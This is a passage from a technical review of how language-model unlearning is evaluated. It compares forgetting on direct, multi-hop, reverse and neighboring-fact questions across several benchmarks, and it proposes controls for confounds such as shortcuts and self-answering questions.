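The models answered more than 80% of direct questions before unlearning but only 61% to 66% of multi-hop questions. To allow for such differences, Qian and colleagues measure forgetting relative to the original model:

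forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning).

Forget quality is one minus the retained share. If accuracy on one form falls from 60% to 24%, the retained share is 0.4 and forget quality is 0.6, or 60%. The table below gives forget quality for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent. Among the methods in the table, PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely words at the points where a sensitive answer would begin, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words from the forget set.

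| Method | Direct | Chain | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Leibniz's law | Shared property | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 14.6 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
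| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | −43.9 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 |

How successful a method appears can depend heavily on the form of the question. The task-vector method had a forget quality of 63.5% on chains but only 27.6% on modus tollens, where the model kept more than 72% of its original accuracy. No form was the hardest for every method. Gradient ascent, for example, did better on modus tollens than on any other form.

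In the tests by Qian and colleagues, chains were not consistently harder to forget than direct questions. Forget quality was higher on chains in eight of the 18 combinations of method and model. But Choi and colleagues found that models could still answer chained questions much better than direct questions about the same facts. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since one study ranked possible answers and the other judged written ones. Damage to the models' ability to combine facts may explain another part. Qian and colleagues report no matching scores for multi-hop questions about retained facts, so their results would count failures from such damage as forgetting.

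A negative score means that the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before. Attention shifting scored −54.8% on modus ponens, so the number of correct answers rose by more than half. If the original model had answered 40% of these questions correctly, the altered one would have answered about 62%. Scores could rise because the original models failed many of the questions. The altered model need not have gained any facts, since unlearning may have changed the way it responds. Under the instructions for judging recovered answers, any response that contains the correct answer counts as correct. If the same rule applied here, a model that began listing several possibilities would have scored higher. A strict known-fact filter would have made negative scores impossible, because accuracy would have started at 100%.

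The benchmark also includes attempts to recover forgotten answers, for example by sampling several responses or compressing the model's weights, and these often succeed.

### Questions that contain their own answer

Elimination questions were one of the two kinds most resistant to unlearning by gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method on all three models. Qian and colleagues conclude that these methods have particular difficulty suppressing this kind of reasoning. But an elimination question may give the model everything it needs to answer. Anyone told that the Minister is either Fudge or Scrimgeour, and that it isn't Scrimgeour, can answer "Fudge" without having heard of either. A question that names only Scrimgeour is a sound test because the model has to remember Fudge.

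The modus tollens example has the same problem. It states both the rule about Dumbledore's students and the exception, so a model can answer it with logic alone. On such questions, low forget quality shows that the model can still reason, an ability a good unlearning method should preserve.

Some of the results don't fit this explanation. If most multi-hop questions contained their own answers, the original models should have answered more than two-thirds of them correctly. After RMU, Llama lost 81.3% of its correct answers to elimination questions, although RMU preserved nearly all of the model's general reasoning ability in the MQuAKE experiments. Missing facts can't account for most of that loss, because the model kept 78% of its correct answers to direct questions. RMU disrupts how a model processes text that resembles the forget set, and a question that lists several familiar names may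 trigger this more strongly than a short one.

A control would help to separate these explanations. The evaluator could replace the names in each question with invented ones, or give the questions to a model that never learned the facts. The evaluator could then drop any question the model still answered correctly, because answering it would not depend on the target fact. The checks on how a question splits confirm which facts belong to it, but not whether the model has to remember them.

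### Should the chained answer disappear?

Choi et al. and Yang et al. count it as a failure when a model still answers a chained question correctly, although the request to forget covered only one fact in the chain. If Tom Cruise wants a model to forget his citizenship, it isn't obvious that the model must also forget that he is a citizen of a North American country.

FaithUn's definition requires this because one shared triple is enough. Choi and colleagues apply the same standard to their example about the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive, but warn that training a model to lose all such knowledge could be catastrophic.

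Wei and colleagues argue that unlearning must take apart the knowledge that supports a target, and Wang and colleagues want to cut every path by which someone could recover it. Both arguments for deeper unlearning are about facts that lead to the target, so they don't settle whether a model should also forget facts that follow from it. The continent of Cruise's country follows from the target, and it reveals the target only if someone can reason backward from it.

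Some chained answers reveal more about the forgotten link than others. "Europe" leaves dozens of possible countries for Louis Joseph, while "United States dollar" leaves only a few for Ellen DeGeneres. Anyone who learns that Tesla's chief executive was born in Pretoria can find his name with a quick search. A privacy test could therefore give more weight to chained answers that narrow down the forgotten link, but none of these benchmarks does so.

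If an unlearned model only has to behave like one that never saw the forget set, it should arguably also be allowed to answer some chained questions correctly. A model that had never read that Cruise is a US citizen might still have read that he is a North American actor, and it would then answer the question about his continent correctly. Under this standard, the same answer from an unlearned model would not be a failure.

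The objection is that a model may reach the same answer by recalling the forgotten fact without stating it, in which case a better question could still extract the fact. Sometimes the response shows how the model reached its answer. When Choi and colleagues asked which continent the home country of the sports team Castres Olympique is in, a model unlearned with gradient ascent and retained data wrote that the country was France and the continent was Europe. One of those two facts was in the forget set, so stating it was a leak under any of these standards.

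When a response contains only the final answer, the evaluator has to decide whether the model was allowed to give it. Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set defines what a method has to forget, and that existing datasets leave this boundary vague. A model that still names Cruise's continent after unlearning would succeed if that fact were in the retain set and fail if it were in the forget set.

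## What the number of hops changes

Shah and colleagues found that, after unlearning, models answered more questions correctly when the questions had more hops. One would expect the opposite, because a chained question gives a model more chances to fail than a direct one. If a model no longer knows who wrote *The Shining*, describing the book by its protagonist, Jack Torrance, should make the author's name harder to retrieve.

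Their main experiment compared twelve methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget famous people in the RWKU benchmark. Nine were versions of gradient ascent, NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. Each of these three methods was run alone, with additional training on retained data, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that data. The other three were the task-vector method; in-context unlearning, which only adds an instruction that the model no longer knows the person; and unlearning via logit difference (ULD), which subtracts the word scores of an assistant model trained on the forget set.

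| Accuracy | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| ULD | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| In-context unlearning | 14.7% | 19.2% | 28.5% |
| NPO | 16.2% | 22.9% | 30.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| DPO | 22.1% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Task vector | 28.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all twelve methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Average retained share | 20% | 28% | 40% |

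Accuracy rose with each added hop for all twelve methods. If every chain had required its target fact and losing those facts had been the only change, three-hop accuracy would have been about 17% (20.4% of 84.1%), half the observed figure.

The retained share, in the last row, rises more steeply with the number of hops than accuracy does. From one hop to three, average accuracy rose by about two-thirds, while the retained share doubled. The original model already missed 16% of the three-hop questions, so a model that had forgotten nothing would score 84.1% on them. On TOFU's invented authors, the two measures move in opposite directions in one case. Accuracy after DPO fell from 33.3% at two hops to 32.1% at three, but the retained share rose from 39% to 41% because the original model's accuracy fell further, from 86.3% to 78.6%.

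The averages for the other models and collections that Shah and colleagues tested show the same rise in retained share.

| Model and facts | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, famous people | 25% | 33% | 48% |
| Granite 3.2 8B, famous people | 20% | 28% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, invented authors | 22% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Harry Potter novels | 10% | 19% | 31% |

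This consistency is impressive, but the sample of people was small. Each result averages three runs, and each run removed 1% of the benchmark's targets. For RWKU, that is two people per run and at most six in all. If the twelve methods were tested on the same people and questions, their results also aren't twelve independent confirmations.

The known-fact filter let through some questions that the original model got wrong, including 16% of the three-hop questions. If the unlearned models answered all of these correctly, they kept only 21% of the original model's correct answers at three hops, compared with 25% at two hops. This is an extreme case, but averages can't rule it out. An evaluator would have to check each question to see which of the original model's correct answers the unlearned models kept.

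### What the activations suggest

Shah and colleagues propose an explanation based on where in the model an answer forms. Llama-3.1-8B processes text through 32 layers in sequence. To find the layer where a name appears, they used Patchscopes, a technique that copies the numbers a model computes at a given layer, called activations, into a second prompt. Their second prompt was "cat is cat, table is table, blue is blue, X is", with the copied activations in place of X. If the model continues with "Stephen King", that layer's activations already represent his name.

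For the direct question "The author of *The Shining* is", King's name appeared in the middle layers. For the two-hop question, which described the book by its protagonist, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King's name in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, King's name almost never appeared for the direct question, but the title and then King's name still appeared for the two-hop question. Shah and colleagues infer that unlearning disrupts the middle layers, which direct questions depend on, and often leaves the route used by multi-hop questions intact.

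This hypothesis is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. The analysis follows one example, chosen because the direct question failed and the two-hop question succeeded, and a quantitative analysis is left to others. Layers 12 to 32 also include the middle of the model, so the two routes overlap. Finding a name in a layer doesn't show that unlearning acted there. A stronger test would be to restore the original weights a few layers at a time and check when the unlearned model can answer the direct question again.

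Damage to the middle layers can't explain why accuracy nearly doubled between one hop and three with in-context unlearning, which changes no weights. An instruction to forget Stephen King may work less well when the question contains nothing obviously connected with him, much as RMU in the SUITE tests seemed to react to the name of the topic.

Later work with the same technique casts doubt on whether the account extends to longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined GPT-J and Llama 3-8B on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer, as in the Stephen King example. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3-8B, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The model can evidently begin to recall an answer before it has worked through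 the chain.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question can directly evoke facts from later in the chain, and that deeper layers then select among them. When they disrupted early activations at the end of the question, the probability of the correct answer fell more in GPT-J than in the stronger Llama model, and the effect in GPT-J grew with the number of hops. Shah and colleagues found the most residual knowledge with three-hop questions, but it is also least certain that models answer these questions through a simple sequence of early and late stages.

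### Better-known facts, clues and shortcuts

The difference between depths may come more from the questions than from the model's layers. The known-fact filter favors facts that a model recalls well, probably most strongly at three hops, where the model has to follow the whole chain. Such facts may be harder to erase. In the experiments on Eval-DU, facts that a model had learned in three wordings were harder to remove than facts it had learned in one.

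This explanation fits what happened when Shah and colleagues prompted the models to solve two-hop questions step by step. Writing out the steps should turn the last one into a direct question. Once a model has written that the book is *The Shining*, it only has to name the author. The unlearned models answered only 20.1% of direct questions correctly, so accuracy on the two-hop questions should have fallen toward that figure if they covered equally well-known facts. It barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.9%, rising for six methods and falling for six. The facts behind the two-hop questions may have survived unlearning better, or the models may have named the author without relying on the steps they had written.

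Longer questions may also contain more clues. One three-hop question describes a protagonist who is the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel, which suggests a horror story even to a model that has never connected the hotel with Stephen King. To correct for such guesses, an evaluator can compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a scale on which 0 matches this never-trained model and 1 matches the model before unlearning. If p is accuracy, a formula with those endpoints is

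R = (p_unlearned − p_never) / (p_original − p_never).

This formula shows how strong the clues would have to be to explain the whole pattern. If nobody can guess the answers to direct questions, the never-trained model would have to answer 9% of the two-hop questions and 21% of the three-hop questions for R to be about 0.20 at every depth. A rate of 21% seems high for questions with open answers, but Shah and colleagues didn't measure the actual rate.

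Their scores give some indirect support for a floor of that size. Across the eleven methods other than the task-vector method, accuracy ranged from 11.2% to 26.4% on direct questions but only from 28.1% to 36.1% on three-hop questions. A straight line fitted to these eleven methods predicts a three-hop accuracy of about 22% for a method that reduced direct accuracy to zero. Including the task-vector method, which is far from the line, lowers the prediction to 13%. Such a floor could come from guessable questions or from facts that none of the methods could remove.

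A change of wording alone is a less likely explanation. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study of unlearning in several languages, compared the questions used in unlearning with reworded versions. The differences on forgotten facts ranged from −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points, and the new wording rarely recovered an answer. Shah and colleagues did find a small effect when they replaced the intermediate entities in two-hop questions with aliases. Accuracy rose for every method, by an average of 2.4 points to 29.4%. The original model scored almost the same with aliases (97.4%) as without them (97.2%), so the aliases hadn't just made the questions easier. But the effect is about a third of the gap between one-hop and two-hop questions.

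A model may also answer a multi-hop question through a shortcut. The evaluator's chain goes from Jack Torrance to *The Shining* to Stephen King, but many texts mention Torrance and King together, so a model could learn to link them directly. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that removing direct shortcuts cuts models' multi-hop performance by nearly a factor of three. It also describes "shortcut neurons" that link the first and last entities and bypass the facts between them.

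Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, show how training can create such a link. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on two facts about each of a set of invented people: whom the person had married and where that spouse was born. When both facts appeared in the same training document, the model could sometimes name the spouse's birthplace without writing down the spouse's name, but when they appeared in separate documents, its accuracy stayed at chance. They suspect that putting both facts in one document makes the person's name directly predictive of the city.

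How much a shortcut matters depends on what the model was supposed to forget. Shah and colleagues wanted it to forget Stephen King altogether, so a direct link from Torrance to King is also a leak. The shortcut undermines only the claim that reasoning over several hops exposed the leak. If the removal request had covered only the triple (The Shining, author, Stephen King), the same answer might have come from a different fact that the model was allowed to keep.

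Questions at different depths can also ask for different things. One three-hop example from Shah and colleagues asks for the author of a book, but another asks who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. The answer to the second is Tabitha King, and its chain uses two facts about Stephen King instead of one. If such questions are more common at three hops, comparing depths mixes the effect of depth with the effect of where the forgotten facts are in the chain.

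This may help explain why other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. In Shah and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the task-vector method's retained share rose from 29% at one hop to 46% at two, one of the largest increases. In Qian and colleagues' tests, all three models retained less on chains than on direct questions under the same method. Qian and colleagues' chains often end in something other than the forgotten fact, such as a continent, whereas Shah and colleagues' usually end in the forgotten person. The results for Mistral-7B on GONE also don't fit a general rule that more hops reveal more retained knowledge.

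### When a model cannot chain facts

The opposite error is to mistake weak reasoning for forgetting. In an extreme case reported by Balesni and colleagues, four models, including GPT-4o, learned individual facts from separate documents and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, a failure that later papers call the two-hop curse.

They tried to fix this failure by controlling which layers of Llama stored the facts. A model works through its layers in order, so it can use the spouse's name to look up a birthplace only if it retrieves the name first. They therefore trained the marriages into the early layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but the model still failed.

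The curse is weaker for facts that a model learned in its original training. When Balesni and colleagues combined an invented fact, such as a person's favorite programming language, with a real one, such as the language's creator, Llama correctly answered about 20% of the chained questions. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so perfect chaining would have scored near 65%. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) attributes part of the advantage of real facts to skills from the original training, such as copying and restating text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models chain facts reliably if the second hop is within the range of their training examples, but fail outside that range even when they can recall both facts.

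Models often fail multi-hop questions about real facts even when they can answer a question about each fact separately. Counts reported by Liu and colleagues imply that, when Llama 3-8B could answer every single-fact question behind an MQuAKE chain, it answered 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the three-hop questions. For GPT-J, the figures were 44% and 27%. An evaluator who gave Llama these three-hop questions without first testing the original model could mistake its 59% failure rate for forgetting when it had forgotten nothing.

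Larger models have become considerably better at multi-hop questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
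| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but give the model more text to process. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Newer models probably do better on all of these questions.

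Greenblatt took more care than most to isolate chaining. The hops in each question were unrelated, which makes shortcuts unlikely, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. A related model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Scores still depended on the choice of facts as well as the number of hops. With better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

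If unlearning damaged a model's ability to chain facts together, the retained share would fall as the number of hops increased, even if every fact survived. Shah and colleagues observed a rise, so such damage can't explain their result and may have made the rise look smaller than it was.

A model may never have properly learned the facts about invented people. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, found this problem in benchmarks for models that process both images and text. These benchmarks mostly teach private details through photographs without names, so the model has to recognize the person and then recall the detail. In a test with one invented identity, the model learned best when 70% of the training questions gave the name and 30% required both steps.

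### Controls for comparing depths

A fair comparison asks for the same target fact at several depths. If the fact is that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, the direct question could be "Who wrote *The Shining*?", and two further versions could identify the book through Jack Torrance and through the caretaker of the Overlook Hotel. Each set should keep its questions at every depth, because dropping only the three-hop questions that the original model misses would again leave the better-known facts at that depth.

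The evaluator should also ask about each hop separately, before and after unlearning. The combination of answers then shows what a chained question adds.

| Target fact, asked directly | Other facts in the chain | Chained question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | The direct question had already exposed the leak |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Residual knowledge that the direct question missed, or a clue or shortcut |
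| Correct | Correct | Wrong | The model has trouble chaining |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Consistent with forgetting |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Forgetting, with possible damage to other facts |

Only the second combination supports the claim that chained questions find knowledge that direct ones miss. Shah and colleagues' Stephen King example is one case, but their averages don't show how often the combination occurred.

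A model never trained on the people in the questions can help to tell residual knowledge from clues in that row. For invented people, this is the model before it learned about them. For celebrities, it would mean retraining a large model without them. Putting invented names and descriptions in the questions instead takes less compute but is less exact. Shortcuts are harder to exclude, but it helps to choose a description that rarely appears in the same text as the answer, or to pair unrelated facts as Greenblatt did.

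Chains made only of retained facts, like those in Choi and colleagues' experiment, would show whether unlearning had damaged the model's reasoning. They should be compared with chains that contain a target fact, have the same number of hops, and had similar accuracy before unlearning.

Comparing methods requires one more control, because a weak method leaves more knowledge to find at any number of hops. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* compares methods only after they have reached the same level of forgetting in the languages used for unlearning. Similarly, an evaluator could run each method until accuracy on direct questions fell to, say, 20%, and then ask the multi-hop questions. In Shah and colleagues' results, the task-vector method had the highest accuracy on both direct and three-hop questions, so it is unclear how much of its 54.1% at three hops comes from a particular weakness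 on multi-hop questions and how much from having removed less knowledge overall.

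## Reverse questions and neighboring facts

If the target fact is that Australia's capital is Canberra, the reverse probe asks which country has Canberra as its capital. This question has only one hop, so a weakness at chaining facts together can't explain a wrong answer. A person who can name Australia's capital can nearly always answer the reverse question, but a language model may not be able to.

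### Why a fact has a direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found this asymmetry in how models learn. They trained GPT-3 models on short statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a work called "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in one group of 30 facts, and after it in another group of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then gave descriptions to the largest model and asked for the names. It answered 96.7% of these questions correctly if the description had come first in training, and none if the name had come first. For the name-first facts, a similar test found that the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

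The models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they store during training. Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent from those 1,573 pairs, it could name the child for only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is probably because few texts mention the parent first. The celebrity result is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained.

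The usual training objective explains the asymmetry. A model learns to predict the next word, so a sentence that runs from Australia to Canberra makes "Canberra" more probable after "Australia" but doesn't train the model to produce "Australia" after "Canberra". *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested training methods that hide some words and make the model restore them. These methods gave models some ability to reverse facts. In one comparison, however, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets when training never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for. The models' activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the two were stored as separate entries. The tests could detect only simple links between them, so a more complicated connection remains possible.

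If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, removing one may not remove the other. Gradient ascent and NPO make "Canberra" less probable after a question about Australia's capital, but neither objective includes the probability of "Australia" after a question about Canberra. This is an inference from experiments on learning. Unlearning could still disrupt everything the model associates with Canberra, in which case it would fail to answer questions in both directions.

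The asymmetry also limits which facts reverse questions can test. A model that learned a fact in only one direction would fail the reverse question even before unlearning, so a known-fact filter would drop that question. Reverse questions therefore mostly cover facts common enough to appear in both orders in the training text.

### Which relations can be reversed

Swapping two entities doesn't always produce a fair question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed question needs an inverse relation that the original fact supports. "Wyatt Ross was born in Oregon" supports the statement that Oregon is Wyatt's birthplace. But "Who was born in Oregon?" has millions of correct answers, so a model that names someone else hasn't necessarily forgotten Wyatt.

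A strict reverse probe requires a relation in which each object has only one subject. Only one of the seven Wikidata relations in the GONE benchmark meets this condition without extra clues.

| Relation | What the reverse question asks | Usually one answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Country with this capital | Yes |
| Director | Film by this director | No |
| Producer | Film by this producer | No |
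| Performer | Work by this performer | No |
| Headquarters | Organization based in this city | No |
| Citizenship | Citizen of this country | No |
| Education | Person who studied at this university | No |

Dahal and colleagues use "capital" as their example of a reversible relation. They instruct DeepSeek-V3, which writes the questions, to allow only one correct answer, and they filter out ambiguous questions. A reverse question about a director would therefore need another clue, such as the film's plot or year. The clue makes the question fair, but it also gives the model a way to identify the film without using the target fact.

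RWKU, the benchmark in which a model must forget a famous person entirely, instead uses reverse questions that describe the person in enough detail that only the target fits. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists nine ways to elicit forgotten knowledge and found reverse questions to be among the effective ones. Which detail revealed the name hardly matters when the model must forget the whole person, but it does matter when the model must forget a single triple, because the model may have used a detail it was allowed to keep.

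### Reverse leaks in GONE

Dahal and colleagues planned as many reverse questions as direct ones, but far fewer remained after filtering.

| Probe | Planned per target | Questions kept | Fill-in-the-blank items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 180 | 144 |
| Paraphrased | 2 | 305 | 263 |
| Reverse | 1 | 110 | 102 |
| Two-hop | 2 | 254 | 134 |
| Three-hop | 1 | 63 | 59 |
| Retained fact | 1 | 122 | 130 |

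The reversal curse would produce such a shortfall through the known-fact filter, and the check for ambiguity probably removed other questions.

The unlearning itself used only the direct questions, with LoRA on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The published score, unlearning efficacy (UE), is one minus ROUGE recall, so it converts to a retained share as follows:

retained share = (1 − UE after) / (1 − UE before).

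On Llama, NPO raised UE on reverse questions from 0.096 to 0.209, so the retained share is 0.791 / 0.904, or about 88%. These shares are based on word overlap with the reference answers, so they only approximate the share of correct answers. The table omits one of the eight methods, ordinary gradient descent, which removed little from either model. AlphaEdit and WISE are knowledge-editing methods, and NEDS is the benchmark authors' own method.

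| Method | Llama: direct | Llama: multi-hop | Llama: reverse | Mistral: direct | Mistral: multi-hop | Mistral: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 83% | 95% | 85% | 2% | 53% | 107% |
| NPO | 39% | 67% | 88% | 1% | <1% | 42% |
| DPO | 40% | 70% | 70% | 22% | 24% | 63% |
| In-context unlearning | 0% | 6% | 36% | 3% | 8% | 74% |
| AlphaEdit | 55% | 73% | 79% | 23% | 37% | 90% |
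| WISE | 73% | 87% | 61% | 32% | 110% | 48% |
| NEDS | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% | <1% | 69% |

With NPO, reverse probes leak on both models, while multi-hop probes leak only on Llama. The fill-in-the-blank versions show the same pattern, with reverse shares of 82% on Llama and 47% on Mistral. An evaluator who added only multi-hop questions to the direct test would have concluded that NPO had almost completely removed the facts from Mistral.

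The pattern extends beyond NPO, with the reverse share higher than the direct share in 13 of the 14 combinations of method and model. Gradient ascent on Mistral is the most extreme case, because it removed almost everything from the direct answers and nothing from the reverse ones. Multi-hop results depend more on the method. On Mistral, gradient ascent left 53%, while NPO left almost nothing. Mistral's multi-hop scores were low before unlearning, however, which makes those shares less reliable.

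In GONE's separate test of everyday facts from ConceptNet, gradient ascent and NPO barely affected Llama's answers, while AlphaEdit and WISE were much more effective. Dahal and colleagues suggest that common sense sits deeper in a model's weights than encyclopedic facts. The uses of everyday objects also appear in far more texts than most directors do, which could make them harder to remove.

### A second test of reverse questions

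The SUITE benchmark provides an independent check. In Peleg and colleagues' experiment on the Challenger disaster, the first version of the training data contained only direct questions. Before unlearning, the model revealed 92% of the facts when asked direct questions and all of them when asked reverse questions.

| Method | Direct | Reverse | Reverse, after training that included reverse questions |
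|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 0% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 24% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 96% |

JensUn trains a model to refuse, and PDU treats forgetting as an optimization problem with a constraint on retained data. NPO's leak disappeared when the training data included both directions, so the data apparently caused it. RMU's leak hardly changed.

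The reverse questions in SUITE are easier than those in GONE, which may inflate these figures. A typical question asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The answer is the name of the topic, and only two shuttles were lost, so a model could guess it without remembering the number of seconds. Gradient ascent with retained data almost eliminated the reverse leak without any reverse training, but accuracy on general knowledge fell from 86% to 64%, so broad damage to the model may partly explain the low leak. JensUn had no such drop. Reverse leaks are common after one-directional unlearning, but a method can avoid them.

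### The same neighbor as leak and as bystander

Reverse questions test the target fact, so a correct answer is always a possible leak. The meaning of answers about neighboring facts depends on the benchmark. GONE and RWKU both test knowledge near the target, but a falling score means opposite things in the two.

GONE's Knowledge Connectivity Score is the model's average ROUGE recall over the probes in the target's neighborhood, which are the paraphrased, reverse and multi-hop questions:

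KCS = (1 / |N|) × the sum of ROUGE recall over all probes in N.

A drop in the score counts as success because it suggests that the model can no longer reach the target by other routes. NPO lowered the score by 0.18 and NEDS by 0.52. Dahal and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a sign of much deeper erasure.

RWKU's neighbor set has 11,379 probes, and a lower score on them after unlearning counts as damage. For each famous person, Jin and colleagues collected the entities that the person's Wikipedia page links to, chose among these by popularity and with GPT-4's help, and wrote questions that the original model could answer. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

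Both readings suit the questions they were designed for. After unlearning, a model should fail a paraphrase of the target question but still answer a question about a film's cast. Questions between these two cases are harder to interpret. If the model can still name a film's director but can no longer give the director's citizenship, it fails the two-hop question that joins these facts. The connectivity score then counts this failure as deeper forgetting, even though the citizenship was not a target of unlearning. A model that produced only nonsense would show the largest possible drop.

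RWKU's results on Llama-3-8B show how much this can matter. Scores are ROUGE recall, and the three training methods changed all of the model's weights.

| Method | Facts to forget | Neighbor facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| In-context unlearning | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 |

Gradient ascent and DPO removed the same amount of target knowledge, but DPO lowered the score on neighboring facts three times as much. An evaluator who counted any loss of neighboring facts as deeper forgetting would rate DPO higher. In Jin and colleagues' version, DPO trained the model to prefer invented descriptions of the person, so the model may have learned to make things up about related subjects too.

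One fact can play both parts in a single evaluation. Shah and colleagues use the triple (The Shining, protagonist, Jack Torrance) to check that a model keeps facts near Stephen King. It is also the first step of their two-hop question about who wrote the book whose protagonist is Torrance. A method that erases this triple scores better on the two-hop test and worse on the retention test. Shah and colleagues report both results and combine them, so the damage at least counts against the method. The connectivity score alone has no such penalty.

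The evaluator can avoid the conflict by sorting neighbor facts before the test. Wei and colleagues do this by measuring whether answers stay unchanged only for neighbor facts outside the supporting subgraph. For a target such as Camila Flores's child, the evaluator would put a fact that helps identify Wyatt in one group and Camila's job in the other, then score each group separately.

### Damage near the target

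Unlearning tends to do the most damage to the bystander facts closest to the target. Shah and colleagues measured this in the knowledge graph of each person they removed. For Stephen King, Jack Torrance's role in *The Shining* is one fact away from King's own facts, and Torrance's occupation is two away. A third group of questions tested whether the model could still use common relations, such as marriage, for unrelated or distant entities.

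| Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B | One fact away | Two facts away | Common relations elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.9% | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| Average of twelve methods | 61.7% | 67.7% | 76.5% |
| In-context unlearning | 34.2% | 52.5% | 93.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| NPO | 47.1% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| NPO with retained data | 65.3% | 71.1% | 81.4% |

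On TOFU's invented authors, the averages were 61.7% one fact away and 66.9% two facts away, almost the same as for the famous people. Shah and colleagues conclude that closeness in the graph predicts unintended forgetting.

Whether the prediction holds depends on the method, however. For the four methods that don't protect other knowledge (in-context unlearning and the plain versions of gradient ascent, DPO and NPO), accuracy was on average 13.6 points higher two facts away than one fact away. For the six versions that used retained data, the difference was only 1.2 points, and both gradient ascent versions among them reversed it. Much of the damage also wasn't local, since the methods lost an average of 23 points even on common relations elsewhere, compared with 37 points right next to the target. In-context unlearning showed the clearest local damage. Its accuracy fell little far from the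 target but collapsed nearby, probably because the instruction to forget a person makes the model avoid anything associated with that person.

Other experiments measure distance by meaning instead of links. SUITE sorts its retained facts into 16 tiers by closeness to the topic. When Peleg and colleagues applied NPO with the simpler training data, the model kept 36% of its original accuracy on the closest tier, 58% on the next five and 80% on the last ten. With RMU, the model answered nothing correctly in the closest tier but lost almost no accuracy on the others.

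*RippleBench* (2025) tests the unlearning of hazardous biology and arranges questions by their cosine similarity to that topic, which compares the directions of the vectors representing two texts. Accuracy fell sharply near the topic and, for nearly all methods, recovered with distance. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same tendency in the model's internal representations, with retained examples closer to the forget set degrading more.

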